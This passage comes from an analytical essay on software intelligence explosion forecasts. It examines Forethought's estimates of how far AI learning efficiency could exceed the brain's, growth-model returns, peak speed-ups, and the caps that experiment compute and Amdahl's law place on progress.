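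The floor on loss also doesn't cap what AI can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with difficult reasoning, so a tiny improvement could reflect a large gain in a rare and valuable skill, or nothing useful. Developers also increasingly train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where a model can learn things that no human ever wrote down.

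### Better experiments or none at all

The coin is more closely related to the multiplier than the floor on loss is. The two companies in the definition have the same compute, so if the one with AI advances 1,000 times faster, it must make as much progress with one week of chip time as the other would with 1,000 weeks. Assuming the human company would keep its chips busy, the AI company has only a thousandth of the experiment compute for each step forward.

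One way to do that is to learn more from each experiment. Suppose one training method produces a model that answers 50% of test questions correctly, and another method's model answers 51% correctly. If the two models get different questions, researchers need about 39,000 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both models get the same questions, and one is right and the other wrong on only one in twenty, about 3,900 questions are enough. Using the same questions therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of ten, but the remaining noise still sets a minimum for this kind of test.

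In principle the savings can be much larger. Twenty clear yes-or-no results can identify the best of about a million training recipes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), while trying the recipes one by one would take about half a million tests on average. But each of the twenty tests would have to rule out half of the remaining recipes, and nobody knows how often such tests are possible in AI research.

The other way is to do without an experiment, as with the coin whose factory record turned up. An AI might deduce a result mathematically or find it in the log of an old training run. It might also determine that the answer wouldn't affect any decision. Statistics doesn't limit these savings, because a question that doesn't have to be tested requires no samples.

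A rough calculation combines the two. Suppose AI avoids a share q (measured by compute) of the experiments the human company would run, and runs each of the others with 1/k of the compute. If thinking used no compute, the multiplier could be at most k/(1 − q). The table gives the share AI would have to avoid to reach a given multiplier.

| Compute saved on each remaining experiment | For a multiplier of 1,000 | For a multiplier of 1,000,000 |
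|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 10 times less | 99% | 99.999% |
| 100 times less | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 times less | None | 99.9% |

AI could reach a multiplier of 1,000 by avoiding 99.9% of experiments, by running all of them on a thousandth of the usual compute, or by a less extreme mixture, such as avoiding 90% and running the rest on a hundredth of the usual compute. For a multiplier of a million, even an AI that needed only a thousandth of the usual compute per experiment would also have to avoid 999 of every 1,000 experiments. No law of physics or statistics forbids this, but it would turn AI research from an experimental subject into something close to mathematics, and AI systems would have to know in advance almost everything that researchers now train models to find out.

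## How inefficient the human brain is as a learner

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected plenty of room for better software, in part because AI may still learn less efficiently than people when it takes over research, and because the brain has its own inefficiencies. Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of both gaps and added them to get a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

### From a human lifetime to the limits of software

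Forethought puts the brain's computing power at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to learn over that time. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. On these figures, the AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person.

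The comparison is fair only if the AI and the person also do equally useful work per operation after they finish learning. Davidson and Houlden assume this because it fits their picture of automated research. A company with enough chips for 10²¹ operations per second would take about four months to complete the training run. The same chips could then run a million AIs at the brain's speed, or roughly 30 copies of each of 1,000 researchers, all thinking 30 times faster than a human.

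Both inputs are uncertain, so the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, and even that range may be too narrow. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites an older estimate by Ralph Merkle of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations per second for the brain, and the low end would make the gap 7 orders of magnitude. If a company automates AI research with a training run of only 10²⁷ operations, the gap would shrink to 3 orders of magnitude, because AI that is already more efficient when it takes over the research has less left to gain.

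The estimate then moves from the brain to the best possible learner, through a list of seven inefficiencies:

| Inefficiency | Gain from removing it | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Little of the data is relevant to AI research | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Poor quality of the relevant data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
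| Biological constraints on the brain's design | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| No one person has all the best genetic variants | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Slow coordination between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied together | 7,300 to 9 × 10¹³ times | 4 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden thought the upper end was extreme and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it from 14 orders of magnitude to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match the brain gives the total of 6 to 16.

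The cut from 14 to 10 is a judgement and doesn't follow from the list. Forethought's paper originally gave the upper total as 12. According to the online discussion of the paper, a reader re-added the figures and got 14, and Davidson corrected the sum but left the cap at 10. The correction raised the possible improvement a hundredfold without changing the estimate. When Davidson tried a cap of 16, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from roughly 15% to about 25%.

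Multiplying all the low figures together, and then all the high ones, also exaggerates the spread. If the seven items were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would have about a 90% chance of lying between 7 and 11 orders of magnitude. One item, the shortage of data, would account for two-thirds of the variance.

Forethought's other figure, about 12 orders of magnitude, builds on the same estimate. The companion note behind it assumes that a future GPT-6 would be trained with 10²⁹ operations, on the basis that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would equal the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That puts AI five orders of magnitude behind the brain. Adding the same 4 to 10 gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

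All these figures describe how much more capable AI could become with the same compute. They don't mean that companies could train the same AI with ten orders of magnitude less compute. That would leave 10¹⁴ operations for the entire training, which the brain performs in a tenth of a second. Davidson and Houlden accept that the compute needed to train a given AI could fall by much less.

This distinction also weakens one of their reasons for caution. They point out that Epoch AI found that training a model as good as GPT-2 became a hundred times more efficient over three years, and found no clear example of a much larger gain. But Epoch AI measured the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Davidson conceded to a reader that this is weaker evidence of how much ability a fixed amount of compute could produce.

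### Whether the brain is starved of data

To estimate the shortage of data, Forethought treats each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, as one adjustable value in a language model. It assumes a person takes in one data point per second, or 10⁹ in thirty years. The Chinchilla experiments suggest that training on about 20 data points per adjustable value makes the best use of compute. For the brain, that would be 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, which would take 63 million years at one per second.

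Besiroglu calculated for Forethought how much compute this imbalance wastes and found that a well-proportioned model could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less. Putting the same numbers into the Chinchilla formula gives a similar result. Limited size adds only 0.007 to the loss, while limited data adds 1.24. A model with about 250 million parameters could reach the same total loss with 8.4 billion data points and about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ training operations.

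Taken literally, this means that a creature with about a quarter as many synapses as a honeybee would match a human if it lived for 270 years. The model is also about the size of the smaller versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a similar amount of text in 2019 and which could barely stay on topic for a page. So at least one assumption must be badly wrong. Either brains don't follow the Chinchilla formula, or people take in far more than one data point per second.

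There are good reasons to doubt that the formula applies to the brain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most about 16 billion adjustable values, and the brain has 6,000 times as many synapses. The models also learned from text, by a method that the brain probably doesn't use. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different.

The number of data points matters just as much. The next table changes only how much data a person takes in, and keeps the brain's total computation at 10²⁴ operations and its synapses at 10¹⁴.

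| Data points per second | Gain from better proportions, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| About 530 | 0 |

(The first row is slightly above Besiroglu's 4.5, partly because of rounding.) With the total fixed, each data point passes through fewer synapses as the data increases. If every synapse had to process every data point, some gain would remain even at 1,000 per second, but the brain would need 600 times more computation than Forethought estimates.

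Whether 1 or 530 is closer to the truth depends on what counts as a data point. One token carries about 2.8 bits of new information for a model as good as Chinchilla. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second, or 360 million tokens' worth each second. On that count, the brain receives 180 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Even 10⁷ bits per second, the estimate that *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives for one retina, would be enough.

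But most of this input is repetitive, and Zheng and Meister doubt that the brain learns much from it. They discuss experiments in which kittens were raised among vertical stripes and saw only edges within about 20 degrees of vertical. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits of information. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) reports that Landauer estimated in the 1980s that people learn about two bits per second and keep roughly two billion bits over a lifetime. The lifetime figure looks like strong support for Forethought's 10⁹ data points.

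But Landauer's figure measures what people retain, while the Chinchilla formula includes all the data a model trains on, most of which the model doesn't retain. A kitten may need to see millions of edges to learn two bits about them, and each edge would count as data. So the evidence on memory doesn't show how much data the brain uses. Fixing this shortage could plausibly yield anything from no gain to about five orders of magnitude, so Forethought's lower bound of one order of magnitude is too high.

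The brain could also be well designed despite a shortage of data. An animal can't live for thousands of years to collect more experience, and in the Chinchilla formula a larger network learns more from the same data, so it makes sense to use extra synapses to learn more from a short life. AI can train on more data than an animal can collect in its lifetime, but only if the data exists. With 10²⁴ operations, the optimal amount under the formula is about 4 trillion data points, and nobody has that many useful examples of how to do AI research.

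In the discussion of Forethought's paper, a reader objected that much recent progress came from using up the text on the internet, and that more AI researchers could not find another source of text like it. Davidson agreed that the model's neglect of data was one of its biggest weaknesses. He suggested that AI systems could write lessons aimed at the skills they lacked, and that these might teach much more than web pages do.

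The items for relevance and quality depend on the same hope. A person can spend at most eight hours a day on focused study, while AI can study all day, and Davidson and Houlden take this threefold difference as the minimum gain from relevance. For quality, they note that a brilliant teacher can greatly speed up learning and that AI might write better lessons than any human. They give no calculation for their upper figure of 300. Some unrelated reading is also useful, since a researcher may get a good idea from another subject.

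### Slow signals and local learning

Biology limits the brain in ways that don't affect software. Davidson and Houlden mention three such limits and estimate their combined effect at 3 to 100 times.

Signals between distant parts of the brain travel at roughly 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres, about two million times slower than light in an optical fibre. This rules out algorithms that need constant exchanges across the whole brain. But slow signals mostly make learning take longer, and the estimate counts operations, not time. The AI's greater speed is also already part of its assumed 30-fold advantage in thinking, so this item includes only the efficiency the brain loses because it can't use those algorithms.

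The brain also can't reuse the same connections in different places. A transformer applies one set of adjustable values to every word in a passage, so what it learns about a word in one position is available in all the others. Computer scientists call this weight sharing. A brain has separate synapses for each part of the visual field and might have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each part. But Zheng and Meister point out that natural scenes have nearly the same statistics everywhere, so development doesn't need to wire each part differently. Genes can build the same circuit thousands of times. This would give the brain some of the benefit of weight sharing in vision, though probably not in subjects as recent as AI research.

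The remaining constraint is that each synapse changes according to nearby activity. When a language model makes a mistake, the training software calculates how much every adjustable value contributed to it and corrects all of them. Neuroscientists don't know how closely the brain approximates this with local signals. If the approximation is poor, AI has a large advantage. But that advantage is a better learning algorithm, which is listed separately as a gain of 3 to 30 times, so this is probably the clearest case of double counting.

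Davidson and Houlden add that chips have their own constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's algorithms and hardware together, while a company that improves only software must work with the chips it has.

### Ten bits per second

The most striking measure of the brain's slowness is Zheng and Meister's estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Other tasks give similar results:

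| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The senses take in about 100 million times as much information as a person's behavior expresses. Zheng and Meister call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single nerve cell can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is roughly the rate for a person's behavior as a whole.

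*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. It therefore doesn't show a hundred-million-fold inefficiency that AI could remove. If a typist hits a key slightly harder, the text doesn't change, so the extra force isn't counted. The computation needed to recognise a face or find a flaw in an argument isn't counted either, however large it is, because the answer may take only a few bits to express. A superintelligence that picked the best of 1,000 proposed experiments every ten seconds would produce only about one bit per second.

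The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the estimate, arguing that it leaves out most of what the brain does to control movement, which happens without conscious thought.

The slow rate matters more for teams. A researcher who spoke for eight hours every day of the year, at 39 bits per second, would convey about 400 million bits. One fast data-centre link can carry that in a thousandth of a second. Forethought suggests that AIs could share their internal activity directly instead of turning it into words, and estimates a gain of 3 to 10 times from better coordination. Faster links may help less than the difference in speed implies, because an AI still has to work out which incoming information is useful. Coordination is also a property of groups, so it's odd to include it in a comparison that starts with one person's lifetime of learning.

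### What differences between people suggest

Evolution does not seem to have perfected the brain. If it had, people would differ little in ability, or at least the best of them would be hard to improve on. But Davidson and Houlden think that combining the best existing genetic variants, and adding more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. They convert this to compute with a rough rule that doubling the brain's lifetime computation adds 30 points, which makes 100 points equivalent to about ten times the compute.

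The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) estimates in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that about 10,000 fairly rare genetic variants cause most of the normal variation in intelligence. Most of these variants lower intelligence slightly, and their effects mainly add up. A person with none of the harmful variants would therefore be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

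Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how far above average a person with no harmful gene versions would be. Suppose that all 10,000 variants have equal effects and that each harmful version has a frequency of 10%. With two copies of each gene, the average person carries 2,000 harmful versions, with a standard deviation of about 42. Someone with none would be 47 standard deviations above the average. If genes explain half the variation in IQ, that is a gap of about 500 IQ points. If the frequency were 1% instead, the gap would be about 150 points.

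By Forethought's rule, 150 to 500 extra points would be equivalent to 30 to 100,000 times the compute, so the 3 to 10 in the list is modest by comparison. But a gain of 500 points shouldn't be taken literally. Geneticists observe that the effects of genetic variants add up among living people, who are nearly all within a few standard deviations of the average. Some variants that help on their own may do nothing, or cause harm, when combined with thousands of others. IQ is also defined by rank in the population, so a score that far above everyone else's has no clear meaning.

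The evidence for the individual variants is weaker than Hsu hoped. He predicted that data on about a million people would be enough to identify most of the variants, and expected researchers to predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years. In 2018, James Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people, but their genetic score explained only 7% to 10% of the variation in cognitive performance. The study isn't a fair test of Hsu's prediction, because it used years of schooling as its measure, which depends on much besides intelligence. Still, Hsu reports a heritability of over 50% from twin studies, and the gap between that and 10% shows that geneticists can't yet say which changes would make a better brain.

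Heritability doesn't show how much room a trait has for improvement, since even an entirely inherited trait could be close to its maximum. Hsu also notes that heritability estimates are much lower where some children grow up with poverty, malnutrition or little schooling.

There is better evidence that higher ability keeps helping in science. Hsu describes an early 1950s study in which the psychologist Anne Roe tested 64 eminent scientists. Their median scores were about four standard deviations above the population average, while most research scientists are about two above it. The sample was small, and the tests can't separate ability from education. But if the difference of about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, is real, it would be equivalent to just one doubling of compute under Forethought's rule.

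It's also unclear whether more intelligent people use their brains' computation better or have more of it. Some genetic variants that raise intelligence may do so by making the brain larger or its cells healthier. An AI company could match that extra computation only by buying more chips, which doesn't count as software progress.

### What the brain does better than today's AI

Some people think the brain is close to its physical limits. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* considers several kinds of efficiency separately, including energy, space, speed and the amount of data needed for learning. Cannell argues that if the brain is near the practical limits, an AI that matches it will have used up most of the available improvements, and progress will then slow.

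The dispute has mostly been about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so 10¹⁵ operations per second is 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, somewhat better than the best chips of early 2025. In the discussion of his paper, Davidson compared this with Landauer's limit and found room for another six orders of magnitude of improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had given a similar figure. Cannell replied that a synapse does a more complicated job than a simple switch, and that moving signals uses most of the energy, so the real limit is much closer. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this analysis.

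This dispute, like Landauer's limit itself, is about hardware. It matters very little to the estimate for software, because a computer could use the least energy that physics allows and still run a terrible algorithm. Cannell's essay sets software efficiency aside, and one reply to it objected that better algorithms could drive rapid progress even if hardware had stopped improving.

The brain's ability to learn from little data is a more relevant strength. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280 books. At 100,000 words each, that is about a billion tokens. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1,400 times as much text. Children need even less, typically hearing fewer than 100 million words by age 13.

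Chinchilla is an especially useful comparison because training it took about 6 × 10²³ operations, nearly the same as Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. With about that much computation, a person can become a leading AI researcher, while Chinchilla still did poorly on school mathematics. Chinchilla stored far more facts than any person, but in the skills that AI research needs, the software of 2022 was far behind the brain.

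Part of the brain's advantage may come from using more computation to make up for less data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how well a language model could learn from only 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used many more parameters than usual, discouraged the models from memorising the text, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that this could match ordinary training with about a fifth of the data, which would close only a small part of a gap of 1,000-fold or more.

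Large experiments give an AI little practice at research taste, so better learning from scarce data could matter more to the progress multiplier than the total room for software improvement. An AI that learned as much from one experiment as today's systems learn from a thousand could choose its next experiment much better.

The brain can be ahead of AI overall and still have serious faults, because the two have different strengths. People learn from very little data, but they die, forget and can't copy what they know into another person's brain. AI systems have none of these problems, and an ideal learner would combine the advantages of both.

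However, today's AI systems already share weights, use non-local updates and train on plenty of data. On the middle values in the list, the shortage of data and the biological constraints make the brain about four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning. Yet the brain is still about four orders of magnitude ahead of the first AI that automates research. If the advantages multiply, Forethought's figures imply, surprisingly, that the brain's learning method is about eight orders of magnitude better than the AI's in other respects.

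Researchers have suggested where such an advantage might come from. Evolution tested learning methods on countless animals, and the 10²⁴ operations don't include that work. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, too few to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, but enough to describe good learning rules and useful starting circuits. People also choose what to look at and test their guesses by acting. Still, a hundred-million-fold advantage is hard to believe. It's at least as likely that the brain's supposed faults reduce its learning efficiency much less than Forethought assumes, which would leave less room above human learning.

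### How much evidence supports the range

The most direct criticism of the estimate is that its ranges are arbitrary. In the online discussion, a reader asked Davidson why better learning algorithms should give a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one, when physical limits barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked for their guesses and had others review the results. He called this item, which in effect covers every improvement not listed elsewhere, "especially ungrounded".

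The reader worried that a long paper with equations and simulations would give people too much confidence in the guesses behind it. Davidson agreed that this was a danger and added more warnings, but he maintained that the list contains some evidence, because the interviews might have turned up no large inefficiencies and instead turned up several. That's a fair argument that the brain isn't optimal, but a much weaker one for preferring a range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to one of 2 to 20.

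Davidson said readers can see roughly how he got the numbers for three items: the shortage of data, the relevance of that data, and human variation. Multiplied together, these give 2 to 7 orders of magnitude above the brain, or only 1 to 2 if the senses supply enough data to remove the shortage. The other four items could add a great deal, but each is a guess that could as easily be too low as too high.

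*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* similarly argues that claims in the wider debate rest on weak data and poorly specified models. A commenter on the post proposed studying how quickly AI is improving on its current weaknesses, such as learning from little data and continuing to learn on the job. Such studies could make the first part of Forethought's estimate, the distance from AI to the brain, more precise, because researchers can give people and machines the same material and compare what they learn. Experiments of that kind can't measure the distance from the brain to the best possible learner, but Davidson thought that a week of research and expert interviews might substantially improve the guess at it.

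## Growth models and the ceilings they imply

Growth models turn a guess about how far software can improve into a forecast of how fast it will improve. Davidson and Houlden built one for Forethought to simulate what happens after a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times faster. They assume that the company's compute stays fixed and that it never pauses for safety checks or legal advice.

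### How the Davidson–Houlden model works

Leaving out constants, the model has three equations:

- Growth of software: dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)
- Research input: R = L^α × C^(1−α)
- Thinking done by AI: L = S

S is the level of software, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and C is the compute for experiments. The exponent α sets how much research depends on thinking relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones developed models of this type in the 1990s to explain why growth needs ever more researchers. This model differs in its last equation, in which better software supplies the researchers.

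Every doubling of software enlarges the AI workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα), but it also uses up easy ideas, which multiplies the pace by 2^(−β). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and define the returns to software research, r, as p/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. With their central values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, each doubling of software makes the next one only about 3.5% faster. With the same p and an r of 2.5, the pace doubles after every five or six doublings of software.

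If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good within a finite time. The model avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* compares this growth to that of the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from about 200 million but only 40 to double from 3.2 billion, and argues that such acceleration is always one part of an S-curve. The model assumes that r falls in a straight line for convenience. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns could worsen much earlier, if many improvements need enormous experiments, or could stay good until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

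The simulations draw three main inputs at random. One is the initial speed-up from automation, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden's surveys and calculations mostly gave higher figures, from 10 to 28. Their equations give 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. They chose 8 because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

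The distance to the limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which comes from their comparison with the brain. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and they reached the median of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate from Epoch AI six years' worth of trends away from where the model begins:

| Step in the estimate | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
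| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value at which acceleration disappears. Davidson and Houlden would put r at 1 to 2 if software alone became more efficient without becoming more capable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all give substantial probability to values above 1, but describes the data as too weak to settle whether r exceeds 1.

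In the simulations, three years of AI progress fit into one year about 60% of the time and into four months about 40% of the time. Ten years of progress fit into one year about 20% of the time and into four months about 10% of the time. With every input at its central value, three years of progress take about seven and a half months.

Davidson and Houlden also started the simulation before full automation and let AI's contribution build up over five years. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%, although they attribute the increase to the more favourable values of r and greater distance to the limit that an earlier start requires.

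### How fast progress gets at its peak

Forethought reports how much progress fits into a period, but its equations also give the highest speed along the way. Progress peaks when r has fallen to 1. Adding up the small changes in pace until then gives

peak speed = f × 2^(pD(r − 1 − ln r)/r)

where f is the initial speed-up, D is the number of doublings between the start and the limit, and r is the starting value.

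D is about 88 doublings, which is the middle estimate of 11 years of AI progress converted at eight doublings a year. A footnote in the paper uses four a year, which would make D 44, but the published results fit eight and not four. Software doubles every three months at the recent pace and supplies only half of all AI progress, so ten years of AI progress correspond to 80 doublings. At four doublings a year, the most distant limit in the range would be only 64 doublings away, and no simulation could contain ten years of progress, yet about 17% of them did.

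The table starts from a speed-up of 8 and uses p = 0.3.

| r at the start | Peak speed if D is 44 | Peak speed if D is 88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.7 | 20 | 50 |
| 2.4 | 59 | 440 |
| 3.6 | 230 | 6,500 |

Doubling r from 1.2 to 2.4 raises the peak speed from about 10 to about 440 times the recent pace. The final adjustment to r, from 1.7 to 1.2, alone lowers the peak from 50 to 10. Davidson and Houlden's range gives r about an 18% chance of exceeding 2.4, so speeds in the hundreds are plausible in their model. Such speeds would be brief, because at 440 times the recent pace software doubles every five hours, and the twenty doublings around the peak would take less than a week.

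With the most favourable values for f, r and D, the peak reaches 550,000. Software would then double every 14 seconds, far too quickly to train a new model after each doubling. Davidson and Houlden's retraining variant therefore uses some of the improvement to shorten training runs. Calculated the same way, the most extreme peak falls to about 130,000 and the peak for r = 2.4 falls from 440 to about 270. In the extreme case, training runs would have to become 4,000 times shorter, going from three months to about half an hour. The variant hardly affects Forethought's main results, because few simulations come near such speeds.

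All of these speeds are relative to the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. Measured against unaided humans facing the same remaining problems, the multiplier keeps rising after the peak and reaches f × 2^(pD) at the limit. This multiplier depends even more on D. Halfway to the limit, the central case gives about 780 with 44 doublings and about 75,000 with 88. At the limit, 88 doublings give about 700 million.

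The 700 million figure assumes that every doubling of AI thinking raises speed by another 23%, however many doublings have come before, which makes it unsuitable as a forecast. In the model, the multiplier stops growing only when software runs out of improvements, and Davidson and Houlden had to guess where that point is.

### From room for improvement to a multiplier

Davidson gave a simpler conversion in the online discussion of his paper. He calculated that, under his assumptions, AI does research 4 times faster with each tenfold increase in effective compute. If that ratio held throughout, the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude that Forethought expects above the brain would multiply the speed-up by 4⁴ to 4¹⁰, or about 250 to 1,000,000. The best-known estimates in the debate would then differ only because people disagree about how much better than the brain a learner can be.

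However, the ratio of 4 follows directly from the model's inputs, so it isn't separate evidence. A tenfold increase in training efficiency is 3.3 doublings. Forethought counts each of those as two doublings of software, and each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^0.3. The pace therefore rises by a factor of 2^(3.3 × 2 × 0.3), or almost exactly 4.

This also shows that the figure already accounts for scarce experiments. The exponent of 0.3 is 0.6, for duplicated work, times 0.5, for the share of research that depends on thinking. If research needed no experiments, the exponent would be 0.6 and the ratio would be 16. A sceptic who divides the million by a further factor for compute bottlenecks would count the same bottleneck twice, unless they think Forethought has understated it.

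Davidson then checked the ratio against Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, in which a company of top researchers would be 6.25 times faster than a company of median ones. He combined this with a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which implies that AI needs a little over two orders of magnitude more effective compute to cross the same gap. The result was a ratio of 2.2 instead of 4. Davidson called the difference fairly big and thought he might have given too much weight to capability improvements.

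| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | Rise in the multiplier at 2.2 | Rise in the multiplier at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 times | 256 times |
| 6 | 113 times | About 4,100 times |
| 10 | About 2,700 times | About 1,000,000 times |
| 12 | About 13,000 times | About 17 million times |

The discrepancy is probably smaller than it looks, because the ratio of 2.2 counts only the gain in capability. Greenblatt expects a million-fold increase in effective compute to also bring 1,000 times more copies and 4 times faster thinking. By Forethought's exponents, the extra copies are worth a factor of 8 and the extra speed a factor of 2. Including them raises the ratio to about 3.6.

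But both ratios describe small steps near the human range, and neither is likely to hold for ten steps in a row. Davidson told a reader that the model makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hoped would roughly cancel out. It treats greater intelligence as equivalent to some number of extra researchers, and it assumes that extra researchers keep helping at the same rate even when there are absurdly many of them. Perhaps no number of average physicists could replace one genius, in which case the first assumption understates the value of intelligence. But unless the gains from intelligence are endless, there is no reason to assume endless gains from extra researchers.

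The ratio could even rise above the human range. A reader of Forethought's paper pointed out that a person who had memorised and understood the whole internet would easily make many discoveries that had been nearly impossible for everyone before them. Each new AI that became the most intelligent researcher in history might similarly find a fresh supply of easy ideas. Davidson thought this was a good argument and suggested testing it by comparing the gain from the tenth-best researcher to the best with the gain from the median to the best. Existing surveys are too small for a reliable comparison.

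Other models make very different assumptions about the room for improvement. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, caps software at 10,000 times its starting efficiency, while Davidson's own 2023 model allowed a factor of 10¹². With a ratio of 4, that difference of eight orders of magnitude alone changes the multiplier by a factor of about 65,000. Both models were mainly meant to forecast when AI would automate most work, and the caps had little influence on those forecasts. AI Futures Project observes that neither model is presented as a good description of what happens after AI research is fully automated.

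### How scarce experiments cap the multiplier

Forethought's equations let thinking replace experiments without limit, because they set the elasticity of substitution between the two at exactly 1. Below 1, the fixed supply of experiment compute eventually caps progress. Economists usually write the more general rule as

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity and the two halves give thinking and compute equal importance at the start. If the company has unlimited thinking and the same compute as before, R can't rise above 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its original level.

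| Elasticity | 10 times more thinking | 1,000,000 times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.95 | 3.1 times | 290 times | About 520,000 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1,000 times | No limit |

A plateau of 1,000 requires an elasticity of about 0.91, and a plateau of a million requires about 0.95. Yet with ten times more thinking, a company would go 2.9 times faster at an elasticity of 0.9 and 3.1 times faster at 0.95. Researchers would have to measure the speed-up very precisely to tell these apart, and no AI company has published data that come close. They therefore can't determine the plateau from ordinary changes in staff and computing budgets.

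Attempts to measure the elasticity confirm this. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their simplest calculation gave about 2.6, which would mean that thinking easily replaces compute and that there is no cap. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute that experiments on the largest models need each year, the estimate for the same four companies fell to about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra compute. The value of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing lies between the two results, but that doesn't make it more reliable.

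The cap also depends on the assumption of equal shares. At an elasticity of 0.9, it falls from 512 to 38 if compute's starting share is two-thirds instead of half, and rises to nearly 20,000 if that share is one-third.

AI Futures Project's newer model uses an elasticity of about 0.87 and gives more weight to compute than to coding. Lifland therefore gets a cap of about 15 from unlimited coding labour, with a 90% interval of 2 to about 200. Equal weights would give a cap of nearly 90.

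### Amdahl's law and tasks that AI can't speed up

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argues that the variety of tasks in AI research could also keep the ceiling low. Besides choosing and coding experiments, researchers clean data, design tests, manage training runs and do many other things. He says speed-ups above 1,000-fold are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of this work. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to limit gains when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

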